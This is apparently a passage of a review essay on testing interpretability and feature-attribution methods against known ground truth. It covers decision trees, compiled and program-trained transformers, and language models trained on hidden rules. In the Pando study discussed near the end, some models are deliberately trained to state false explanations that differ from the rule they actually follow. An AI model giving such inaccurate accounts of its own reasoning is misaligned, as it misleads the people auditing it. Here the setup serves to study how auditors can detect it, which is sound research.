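Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, argue for Shapley values using a tree that puts a patient's risk at 80 if the patient has both fever and a cough and at 0 otherwise, which is the "and" tree multiplied by 80. The tree tests fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms, Saabas's method gives fever 20 and cough 40. A second tree adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough and tests cough first. The cough now matters more, but Saabas's method lowers its credit to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

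The distortion grows with depth. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports that when a tree requires several conditions at once, Saabas's method gives splits near the root much less credit than splits near the leaves. For example, if a tree requires five independent conditions that each hold half the time, each condition met doubles the expected output, so the last feature tested gets 16 times as much credit as the first. The method has been widely used, and *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) reports that the popular tree library XGBoost relied on it.

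Lundberg and colleagues also showed the fever tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. Most often they split it equally, as Shapley values do. Fewer favoured fever, and fewer still favoured cough, as Saabas's method does. These answers are evidence of plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because they show which division people find natural. The consistency argument is stronger, but it concerns how much each feature affects the output, and two equal values don't show which test the tree ran first.

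Even Shapley values can depend on a tree's layout under some methods of computing them. TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm devised by Lundberg and colleagues, handles an unknown feature by following both branches and weighting each by the share of training items that took it. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, built two trees that compute the same function, but TreeSHAP ranks different features first for a non-negligible part of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a pair of equivalent trees for which one feature's Shapley value changes sign. A lender's choice between two equivalent trees could therefore change the main reason given on a refusal notice.

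Filom and colleagues consider TreeSHAP's sensitivity to a tree's layout a defect and recommend a version of Shapley values that depends only on inputs and outputs. A method must be somewhat sensitive to layout to recover the path, but TreeSHAP's sensitivity does not reveal it. On the two "and" trees, TreeSHAP gives each input 0.375 regardless of which test comes first.

### Results on a search collection

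Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage tested two black-box methods made for ranking models, LIRME and EXS. Each method creates altered copies of a document's features (2,000 in this experiment) and has the ranking model score them. It then fits a simpler model to the scores, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and presents that model's weights as the explanation. LIRME fits a linear model and pushes small weights to zero. EXS fits a support vector regression and makes its copies by replacing randomly chosen features with their averages.

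The data came from MQ2008, a public collection of search queries. Each document has 49 features, such as how well its title matches the query. The experimenters used 471 queries to train a single tree four splits deep and a LambdaMART model that combined three trees of depth 20. They then explained the models' scores for 1,963 documents from 156 test queries.

They compared explanations with references in three ways:

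- Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings of the features. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.
- Euclidean similarity depends on the distance between the two lists of numbers.
- AUC measures how well an explanation separates the top K features from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They set K to 10 by default.

The next table gives the averages.

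| Model | Measure | LIRME, node value | EXS, node value | LIRME, frequency | EXS, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | AUC | 0.652 | 0.697 | 0.652 | 0.697 |
| Single tree | Spearman | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.291 | 0.303 |
| Single tree | Euclidean | 0.825 | 0.848 | 0.610 | 0.626 |
| LambdaMART | AUC | 0.567 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.595 |
| LambdaMART | Spearman | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
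| LambdaMART | Euclidean | 0.819 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.730 |

EXS did slightly better on the single tree. For LambdaMART, the paper's text states that LIRME did best on every measure, but its results show that EXS did better on AUC. Most of these gaps are small compared with the variation between documents. On the single tree, for example, the Spearman scores differ by about 0.01 and have standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.14.

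Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage conclude that neither method is acceptably accurate on AUC or Spearman, and they describe the rank correlations as negligible. That is too harsh for the single tree, because a nearly perfect explanation would not score much higher. No path in that tree tests more than four features, so at least 45 of the 49 reference importances are zero. If an explanation ranks the four path features correctly but gives the other 45 tiny, unequal values, its rank correlation cannot exceed 0.47, because those 45 are tied in the reference. For a path that tests only one feature, the limit is 0.24. The average limit over the tree's leaves, weighted by the share of training items that reach each one, is about 0.37, so 0.30 is a fairly good score. Only an explanation that gives features off the path exactly equal values, such as zero, can exceed these limits.

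The AUC scores have a similar problem. A reference list of ten features includes at least six that the path never tested, and which ones depends on how the software breaks ties. An explanation that ranks the four path features first and orders the rest at random would average only 0.7. Scores fell as K grew, as expected if the extra entries were arbitrary. A list of ten also includes every path feature under either conversion, which is why both references give the single tree the same AUC scores.

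The low scores for LambdaMART are harder to dismiss, because its paths have 8 to 20 splits. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage suggest that explanations become less accurate as models become more complex. But two models are weak evidence for a trend, and within each model, path length made no clear difference to AUC or Spearman.

### Counting the features on the path

Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, use a simpler check that needs no reference importances. They train a shallow decision tree, take the features on an item's path as the true explanation, and count how many of them an attribution places in its top half:

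recall = (path features in the top half of the attribution) / (all features on the path).

Lahiri and Edakunni compared LIME with their own method, LMTE. LMTE generates realistic data around the item being explained and fits a linear model tree, a small tree with a linear model in each leaf, to the studied model's predictions. On three medical data sets, LMTE had a recall of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.82, against 0.72, 0.81 and 0.98 for LIME. They consider both methods highly faithful. But 0.72 is a modest result, because a random ranking would average about 0.5 when half of all features count as top features.

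Recall can detect some differences between equivalent models. When both inputs of the "and" tree are 0, the path contains only the feature tested first, so an explanation that ranks x1 first has a recall of 1 for the tree that starts with x1 and 0 for the other. When both inputs are 1, both features are on the path but the top half of the ranking holds only one, so every ranking gets 0.5. Recall also doesn't measure the order of the tests, their thresholds, or whether the explanation ranks irrelevant features highly.

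### From trees to neural networks

Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage name the restriction to trees as the main limitation of their approach. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, try to remove it by converting a network into an equivalent tree. Their algorithm, RENTT, is exact for networks built from a common type of unit that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. For all inputs that make the same units output zero, the network's output is the same weighted sum of the original features. The tree's splits determine which units output zero, and its leaves hold the resulting weights. To keep the tree manageable, RENTT builds only the branches that the training data reach.

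Most of the networks that Monke and colleagues used to compare explanations had 12 hidden units, and the largest had 96. By extrapolation, converting a network with 10,000 hidden units to a tree would take between 3 and 30 minutes but need up to 630 gigabytes of memory. The trees are too complicated to read directly because each split can involve every feature. Monke and colleagues therefore reduce each leaf to a reference attribution, in which a feature's contribution is its weight times its value.

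LIME, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and the related method BreakDown had relative errors of 153% to more than 10,000% against this reference. A difference in definition can cause much of this error. On a network trained to return the absolute value of its one input, SHAP and BreakDown matched the reference except for a constant offset of 0.5, because they measure contributions relative to the average output. Monke and colleagues leave such offsets in the comparison but acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that a comparison like theirs may favour the meaning the researchers prefer.

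Their reference also discards the path. The weights in a leaf are the slopes of the network's output, which anyone could estimate by making small changes to the inputs. Two networks that compute the same function by different steps would therefore get the same reference. The tree does not exactly match the network's steps either. If it tests units from the same layer one after another, whoever builds the tree chooses their order, because the network does not compute any of them before the others.

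Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, also reject output matching as a test of explanations. They test nine methods on artificial data, where they can remove part of an input without making the input unnatural. But their reference importance for a part is how much the output changes when they remove it, so models that always give the same output again get the same reference importance. In the "and" trees, when both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 lowers the output by 1, so x1 and x2 get equal importance whichever one the tree checks first.

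Results on trees support only limited conclusions about networks. If a black-box method misses the features that a four-split tree uses, there is little reason to trust it on a larger model. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) found notable disagreements between explanation methods on tree-based models, even over whether a feature's importance was positive or negative. Success on a tree is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on a network. A tree's output stays flat and then jumps at a threshold, while a network's output usually changes gradually, so a method may approximate one well and the other badly. A tree also skips the tests on branches it does not take, while a standard network computes every unit for every input, so a list of the units that ran would not identify the network's path.

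Researchers also cannot use trees to test many of the methods designed for networks. Gradient-based methods, which use the slope of the model's output, return zero almost everywhere on a tree. Methods that ablate activations need a network, and checking whether they recover its steps requires already knowing those steps.

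## Networks built to carry out known steps

Researchers can build a neural network to follow a program whose steps they already know. They can calculate the network's weights, the numbers that training would normally set, directly from the program. They can also train the network and penalise it whenever its internal signals depart from the program. They then test an explanation method by running it on the finished network and comparing the steps it reports with those of the program.

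### From three lines of code to a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or characters, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position. Each layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention layers contain one or more heads, which bring in information from other positions. MLP layers work on each position separately.

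Tracr's programs are in RASP, a language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 around operations that transformers can perform. The main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")`
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)`
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)`

The first line marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if not. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions.

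Tracr first builds a graph of which operations use which results and lists the values each result could take. It then converts the operations one at a time, turning those on single tokens into MLP blocks and those that select and average into attention heads. Finally, it assigns the heads and blocks to layers so that each runs after those it depends on, reserves separate space in the residual stream for each result, and writes out the weights.

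The compiled network has four layers and keeps 14 numbers per position. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The table follows the sequence x, a, c, x through the layers.

| Layer | Result added | At x | At a | At c | At x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | none | | | | |
| MLP 1 | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
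| MLP 2 | none | | | | |

The first and last layers do nothing and are there because the design alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. One head in the second attention layer carries out the second and third lines of the program. At the letter c, it averages the marks at the first three positions (1, 0 and 0) by giving each position a weight of about one third.

The true path therefore runs from the tokens to the first MLP layer, then to that head, and then to the output. The head also uses the positions from the input. An explanation in which the head reads the tokens directly would be wrong, even if it predicted every output correctly.

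This ground truth has limits. Swapping the first two lines of the program would give the same network, because neither line uses the other's result. A compiled network also runs every layer on every input, as other standard networks do, so it has one known procedure rather than a separate path for each input.

### Training a network to follow a program

Compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and each intermediate result has its own place in the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more like trained networks by training a compressed version to match the original's final output and the output of each layer. They shrank the fraction network from 14 numbers per position to 6 without hurting its performance.

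The compressed version of a network that sorts numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The original stored each token's destination as a row of zeros with a single 1, while the compressed version seemed to store it as one number. The program that the original was built to carry out was therefore no longer an exact account of the compressed network, even though the training had rewarded matching layers.

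*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) enforces the match differently, with interchange interventions. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, but gives one component the activation it would have on another input, the source. After the same swap in the program, the program and the network should give the same output.

In the fraction program, suppose the base is x, a, c, x and the source is a, a, c, x. The source's marks are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so swapping them in makes the program return 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. A network that follows the program will return the same values when its corresponding MLP layer receives the source's activation. But a network that bypasses this layer and counts the x's directly from the tokens will still return 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and training will penalise it.

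Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2022. It constrains only the components that the experimenter has matched to a step in the program, so the remaining components can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues add a penalty for that, which gives three losses. Here b is the base, s the source, and y the correct output for b:

- Match: the difference between the program's output and the network's output when both run on b with a matched step taken from s.
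- Strictness: the difference between y and the network's output on b with an unmatched component taken from s.
- Behaviour: the difference between y and the network's output on b with no swap.

InterpBench contains 86 networks. The researchers trained 85 of them on Tracr programs, for tasks such as spotting spam keywords or removing repeated tokens. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from an existing collection. The last network follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed earlier for a language task in GPT-2. Most analyses in the paper use 16 of the Tracr-based networks. These 16 passed every swap test on held-out inputs, for both matched and unmatched components.

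InterpBench networks are closer to normally trained networks than compiled networks are. Gupta and colleagues ran a circuit-finding method on several versions of the same tasks and ablated the parts it rejected. Across different settings of the method, the resulting accuracy of InterpBench networks correlated at 0.80 with that of normally trained networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks.

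It is less certain that the networks follow their programs. Swapping any single component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none. But in one task, half of the components outside the circuit each changed at least 75% of outputs when they were set to zero instead. Replacing all the outside components at once with their averages left accuracy between 63% and 100% on the 14 classification tasks, and at 0% and 52.5% on the two numerical ones.

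Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that zeroing is widely considered unreliable and that ablating many components at once can produce unfamiliar activations. The 0% result also depends on a strict definition of error, and rises to 84% if outputs may differ by 0.25 instead of 0.05.

These explanations are reasonable, but several outside components could also have learned to compensate for one another, because the strictness loss for the 16 main networks swapped only one at a time. Gupta and colleagues later trained the other 69 Tracr-based networks with about half of the outside components swapped at once to discourage this, but their comparison of circuit-finding methods uses the earlier 16.

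### Scoring a recovered circuit

A circuit-finding method returns a set of connections between components, or edges, which the experimenter compares with the known circuit. Suppose the true path has 5 edges and the method returns 6, of which 4 are right. Then

precision = right edges returned / all edges returned = 4/6 = 0.67

recall = right edges returned / all true edges = 4/5 = 0.80.

Low precision means the method reports connections the network doesn't use for the task, and low recall means it misses connections the network does use.

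Most methods have a setting that controls how many edges they return, so Gupta and colleagues vary it and plot recall against the false-positive rate, the share of edges outside the circuit that the method wrongly returns. They report the area under this curve (AUC), which Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage also used. AUC can be high even when most of the returned edges are wrong. In a network with 1,000 edges outside the circuit, a method that returned 4 right edges and 20 wrong ones would have a false-positive rate of only 0.02 but a precision of 0.17.

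They compared these methods:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, testing each edge by intervention and removing it if the effect is below a threshold.
- Subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. One version selects components and another selects edges.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once from gradients. A variant, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points.

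The table compares ACDC with the other methods on the 16 networks. The middle column gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
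| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

An earlier study by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, which relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, could not clearly separate ACDC from subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is substantially better than both versions of subnetwork probing. This overstates its lead over the edge version, which is fairly consistent across networks but tiny. The effect size of 0.54 is below the range they class as small. The evidence for consistency comes from the p-values, which fit a paired test, although they report an unpaired one. A paired test compares the methods network by network.

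The other two gaps are large, but the design of the experiment may partly explain them. The component version of subnetwork probing does not return edges, so the researchers counted every edge between two selected components as returned, which can add wrong edges. EAP depends on gradients, which were very small in the InterpBench networks, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap test. However, EAP-IG also uses gradients and did about as well as ACDC.

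Researchers can also use known circuits to test the scores they rely on when the circuit is unknown. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found on ten InterpBench tasks that such scores sometimes rank the worse of two circuits of the same size above the better one.

Even perfect precision and recall leave part of the path unchecked, because a list of edges does not specify what each component computes. The two sorting networks, for example, could have the same edges even though they store a token's destination differently.

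### Ground truth about inputs alone

Constructing the data is easier than constructing the network, but the ground truth then covers only which inputs matter. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes on a grey surface. Each picture comes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The software that generates the pictures records where every object is, so the researchers can mark the pixels of the object each question is about.

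CLEVR-XAI has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions about single objects and 100,000 more complex ones. The researchers trained a network on a separate set of such questions and scored attributions of its correct answers:

mass accuracy = importance on the target object's pixels / importance on all pixels.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution, did best of ten methods on simple questions. It scored 0.85, compared with 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.49 for the plain gradient. These figures use each method's best settings on the benchmark. Integrated gradients scored 0.27 when the baseline image was black instead of grey.

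The software also writes a small program for each question, which filters the objects step by step to reach the answer. Nothing in the training makes the network follow this program, so the network's own steps may differ. Arras and colleagues use the program only to decide which objects are relevant, and even this is ambiguous for complex questions. One of their examples involves finding a small brown sphere and then the other objects of the same size. The relevant objects could be the sphere alone, all the small objects, or every object the program selected at any step. The researchers therefore provide a separate answer key for each interpretation.

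Samek told BIFOLD, his research institute, that "we know exactly what the model has to look at to answer the question". Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish this kind of knowledge about the task from knowledge about the model. Ground truth about the data identifies the features that determine the correct label, while ground truth about the model identifies the features that influence its prediction, even if it should not be using them. For the husky classifier that relies on snow, ground truth about the data would be the dog, and ground truth about the model would be the snow. A test based on ground truth about the data would penalise an explanation for correctly showing that the model relies on snow.

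Arras and colleagues try to address this gap with questions about colour, which the network can answer only by using the target object. The attribution methods scored about the same on these as on other questions, so they conclude that the network focuses mainly on the target whatever the question. But this check relies on the methods being tested. The network also compares every pair of positions in the picture, so it may use other objects to work out which sphere is the tiny one. An attribution that gave those objects some importance could then be correct but score lower.

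Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build their September 2026 framework on ground truth about the model. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures that Hesse and colleagues made in 2023 from parts such as beaks and wings. The reference importance of a part is the change in the model's output when the experimenter removes that part. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures are familiar to the model. The 2026 framework extends this method to black-and-white silhouettes, time series traced from their outlines, and tables of numbers. The reference importance describes the trained model, so it still applies when that model performs poorly, as the time-series classifier did.

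The researchers measured how closely attributions matched the reference on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best scores were 0.38 for silhouettes, 0.52 for time series and 0.98 for tables. The plain gradient achieved the score for tables, but it had an advantage. In the tables, the experimenter lowers a feature by one of 100 small steps instead of removing it, so the reference is almost the same as the slope the gradient measures.

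Either kind of ground truth could establish that the x's matter in the fraction task, but not whether a network marks them and then averages the marks, as the compiled network does.

### The case for testing on artificial networks

Researchers know exactly what a compiled network does, but ordinary training would be unlikely to produce one like it. Training a network toward a program gives more natural weights but leaves some doubt about whether the network follows the program. Removing the strictness loss may make these networks slightly more natural still. Their correlation with normally trained networks was 0.86 without it and 0.80 with it, though Gupta and colleagues consider such differences too small to support firm conclusions. Pando uses language models trained on hidden decision-tree rules, so there is similar doubt about whether its models follow those rules.

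As with decision trees, the usual reply is that an artificial test can still rule methods out. Lindner and colleagues call such a test a minimum bar rather than a full validation. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in their networks will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. Their benchmark is closer to a best case than to the "worst-case analysis" they call it, because the networks are very small and each performs a single task.

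This reply is persuasive only if the method fails for reasons that would also apply to ordinary networks. EAP's poor result may not meet that condition, since the training could have caused the unusually small gradients. Lindner and colleagues likewise warn that some methods may depend on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack. If a method failed on both compiled networks and networks trained toward a program, the failure would be harder to attribute to the networks being artificial, because the two kinds are artificial in different ways.

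Success is again weaker evidence, because circuits tend to be harder to find even in networks that are only somewhat more realistic. In all but five tasks, ACDC's edge scores were at least as high on compiled networks as on the more realistic InterpBench networks.

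## Language models trained on hidden decision-tree rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted known rules in a full language model, far larger than the InterpBench networks. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights, and tested whether interpretability tools help an outsider predict each copy's decisions. Unlike Gupta and colleagues, they trained the copies only to produce the right outputs and did not constrain the internal signals.

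### Planting a rule

In the car-purchase scenario, the model reads a description of a car and answers yes or no on whether to buy it. The description has ten fields. Brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition each take one of two values, and year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price are numbers. Two other scenarios have the same form. In one, the model chooses a film, and in the other, it judges whether a request to an AI system violates a policy.

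For each copy, the researchers drew a random decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A tree of depth d tests the same d of the ten fields on every path from root to leaf, although the order can differ between branches. A tree of depth 1 might be "buy if the car is used". They trained the copy on 100,000 examples labelled by its tree and phrased in about 1,000 ways, and kept it only if it was more than 95% accurate on 2,000 further examples.

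They also varied what the copies learned to say about their decisions:

- With no explanation, the training answers were only "yes" or "no".
- With true explanations, each answer came with a reason taken from the tree, such as "yes, because the condition is used".
- With false explanations, the reason came from a second tree that used none of the same fields. The yes-or-no answer still followed the first tree.

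There were 20 copies for each combination of depth, scenario and type of explanation. The test of a tool then had three steps:

1. GPT-5.1 receives ten cases with the copy's answers, along with the tool's output on those ten cases.
2. GPT-5.1 writes a rule in plain language that fits them.
3. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other cases, and the score is the share of its answers that match the copy's.

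### When asking would have been enough

Zhong and colleagues designed the three types of explanation to address what they call the elicitation confounder. Suppose a tool helps an auditor discover that a model buys only used cars. If the auditor could have learned this by asking the model, the tool's success is little evidence that reading internal signals is useful.

They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the labelled cases, V the model's stated explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, then

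0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

The term I is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the cases, the explanation and the new input. If the tool adds no such information, it cannot raise the best possible accuracy.

The limit is loose when the tool adds information, because a gain of five percentage points requires only 0.005 nats of information, less than 1% of the 0.69 nats in a yes-or-no answer where both outcomes are equally likely. The limit also applies only to the best possible predictor. GPT-5.1 may overlook patterns in the ten cases, so a tool could improve its predictions by drawing attention to those patterns.

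### Accuracy by method

The experiment compared these additions to the ten cases:

- The plain gradient measures how strongly the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each token. A field's importance is the sum over its tokens.
- RelP, or relevance patching, passes relevance back through the network using modified gradient rules, and is related to the layer-wise relevance propagation that Arras and colleagues tested.
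- The logit lens applies the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for words, to the activations of earlier layers.
- Token similarity lists the tokens whose input representations most resemble the activations.
- The sparse autoencoder tool lists the features with the largest effect on the answer by gradient, each with an automatically written description.
- Circuit tracing links such features into a graph that runs from the input to the answer.
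- Asking means starting the copy's reply with its own answer and the word "because", and recording the next ten tokens.

One copy of the model was trained on the rule to buy used cars. When it was given a used white BMW, RelP assigned the highest importance to condition (7.85). Price came second (6.82), although the rule ignores it, and colour came last (0.91).

Two further baselines use only the ten cases and no language model. The tree search generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict the cases, and takes a majority vote among the rest. The nearest-neighbour method copies the answer of the most similar case. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 90% intervals for the averages over all depths. The single-depth columns are for copies trained without explanations, and their intervals are at most ±4.0 at depth 1, ±5.2 at depth 2, ±3.5 at depth 3 and ±2.5 at depth 4.

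| Added to the ten cases | No explanation, all depths | True explanations | False explanations | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 77.6 ± 2.2 | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 72.8 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.2 | 94.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 |
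| Token similarity | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 73.5 ± 2.3 | 75.1 ± 2.3 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 63.7 | 58.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 ± 2.3 | 72.0 ± 2.3 | 74.9 ± 2.2 | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 ± 2.4 | 70.7 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 |
| Asking | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 |
| Nothing | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
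| Tree search (no language model) | 77.1 ± 2.2 | 76.3 ± 2.2 | 78.5 ± 2.1 | 97.3 | 86.6 | 66.2 | 58.2 |
| Nearest neighbour (no language model) | 65.1 ± 1.3 | 64.7 ± 1.3 | 66.0 ± 1.3 | 72.8 | 67.4 | 61.1 | 59.0 |

Without explanations, RelP added 4.7 points to GPT-5.1's score from the cases alone, and the plain gradient added 2.9. With false explanations, they added 3.7 and 2.6. RelP helped most when there was the least other evidence, and its lead was about 10 points in both conditions when GPT-5.1 was given three cases instead of ten.

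The other white-box tools gave no reliable gain. Zhong and colleagues say they all scored within about one point of the cases alone, but circuit tracing scored 1.7 points lower without explanations and 2.3 points lower with true explanations.

RelP's lead over the cases alone was largest on the copies with true explanations, at 6.4 points, but asking did even better. Because of this confounder, an experimenter who left out the asking condition would have credited RelP with a large gain on models that readily state their own rules. However, only the asking agent saw any explanation text, so these comparisons do not measure how much RelP would add for an auditor who had already asked.

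The gains are modest relative to the uncertainty. Without explanations, RelP's interval is just above the interval for the cases alone, and with false explanations the two overlap. Because every method was tested on the same copies and cases, intervals for the differences between methods would be more informative than separate intervals for each. The training format also matters. On car-purchase copies trained and tested on one fixed sentence format, without explanations, RelP's lead was 2.2 points and the plain gradient's was 0.5.

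The tree search scored 78.5% on copies with false explanations, nearly matching RelP's 78.7% without using the model's internals. It had the advantage of correctly assuming that the rule was a tree. Still, its score shows that GPT-5.1 left some of the information in the ten cases unused, so a higher score does not by itself prove that a tool supplied new information.

An automated search for a better method supports the same conclusion. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, try 78 versions over about 25 hours. The best version beat RelP by 2.0 points on car purchases without explanations and by 0.8 points on copies with false explanations. One of its improvements was a list of simple candidate rules, with thresholds chosen to fit the ten cases.

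### Naming the right fields

The researchers also checked whether the written rule mentioned the right fields. They combined precision and recall into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In one example from the automated search, the true rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain. GPT-5.1 wrote that the model buys white cars with front-wheel drive. Both fields it named are correct, but it missed horsepower, so precision is 1, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.80. GPT-5.1's rule correctly predicted 75% of the other decisions.

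The next table gives average F1 in per cent, again with 90% intervals.

| Added to the ten cases | No explanation, all depths | True explanations | False explanations | Depth 1, no explanation | Depth 4, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 78.4 ± 2.7 | 75.7 ± 3.1 | 75.6 ± 3.1 | 98.6 ± 1.7 | 56.7 ± 5.2 |
| Plain gradient | 73.6 ± 3.1 | 71.4 ± 3.4 | 73.7 ± 3.1 | 97.5 ± 3.1 | 48.3 ± 4.8 |
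| Logit lens | 62.1 ± 4.0 | 60.4 ± 3.8 | 65.1 ± 3.8 | 92.8 ± 5.5 | 32.3 ± 5.1 |
| Token similarity | 62.4 ± 3.9 | 61.6 ± 3.9 | 63.4 ± 3.9 | 93.9 ± 4.9 | 35.7 ± 5.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 63.2 ± 3.8 | 58.2 ± 4.0 | 64.7 ± 3.7 | 91.7 ± 5.2 | 38.0 ± 4.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 60.2 ± 4.0 | 57.0 ± 4.0 | 65.6 ± 3.8 | 86.2 ± 7.4 | 37.3 ± 5.7 |
| Asking | 65.7 ± 3.8 | 80.5 ± 2.9 | 56.2 ± 4.3 | 97.8 ± 2.9 | 40.9 ± 5.6 |
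| Nothing | 61.6 ± 3.9 | 60.1 ± 3.9 | 64.2 ± 3.9 | 92.5 ± 5.1 | 34.0 ± 5.3 |
| Tree search | 68.0 ± 3.1 | 66.6 ± 3.0 | 70.7 ± 2.9 | 93.0 ± 3.8 | 45.0 ± 5.2 |

RelP's advantage is much clearer here. Without explanations, it led the cases alone by 16.8 points, and by 22.7 points at depth 4. Its lead in accuracy at depth 4 was only 3.6 points, because a predictor also needs the thresholds and how the fields combine, which an importance score does not provide.

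### Why the gradient methods did better

To explain these results, Zhong and colleagues took 80 car-purchase copies trained without explanations and turned each tool's output into one score for each of the five two-valued fields. They then measured how much of the variation in those scores comes from which field is being scored, how much more comes from the field's value, and how much more comes from whether the field belongs to the planted rule.

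| Tool | Which field it is | Value of the field | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Almost half of the variation in the logit-lens scores comes from differences between fields, so a field may score highly whether or not the copy uses it. RelP's scores depend mainly on whether the field is in the rule. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gradient methods track how the model computes its decision, while most of the other methods reflect how it represents the task.

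This explains the logit lens results well, but the sparse autoencoder results less well. The autoencoders' scores counted only features whose descriptions mentioned a field, and the descriptions of features ranked by gradient almost never did. For the used BMW, two of the highest-ranked features in the last layer had descriptions about artistic expressions and legal standards. The features may have carried information about the car that their descriptions left out. The analysis did not cover circuit tracing, so that method's poor results remain unexplained.

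The phrase "decision computation" is also too strong for the plain gradient. Fields in the rule can generally change the answer, and the gradient measures how the answer responds to small changes in the input, not the model's intermediate steps. RelP depends on the network's internal structure, but the experiment uses it only to rank fields.

### Rules and paths

Zhong and colleagues use the trees as an approximate ground truth about which fields and thresholds determine the answer. It is approximate because a copy may disagree with its tree on up to 5% of cases. They do not claim that the copies run decision trees internally.

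This experiment cannot test whether a tool recovers the order of a tree's tests. Two trees that give the same answers but run their tests in a different order, as the two loan models do, label every training example identically. A copy trained on those labels without explanations would be the same whichever tree the researchers had used, so no tool could identify the tree from the copy.

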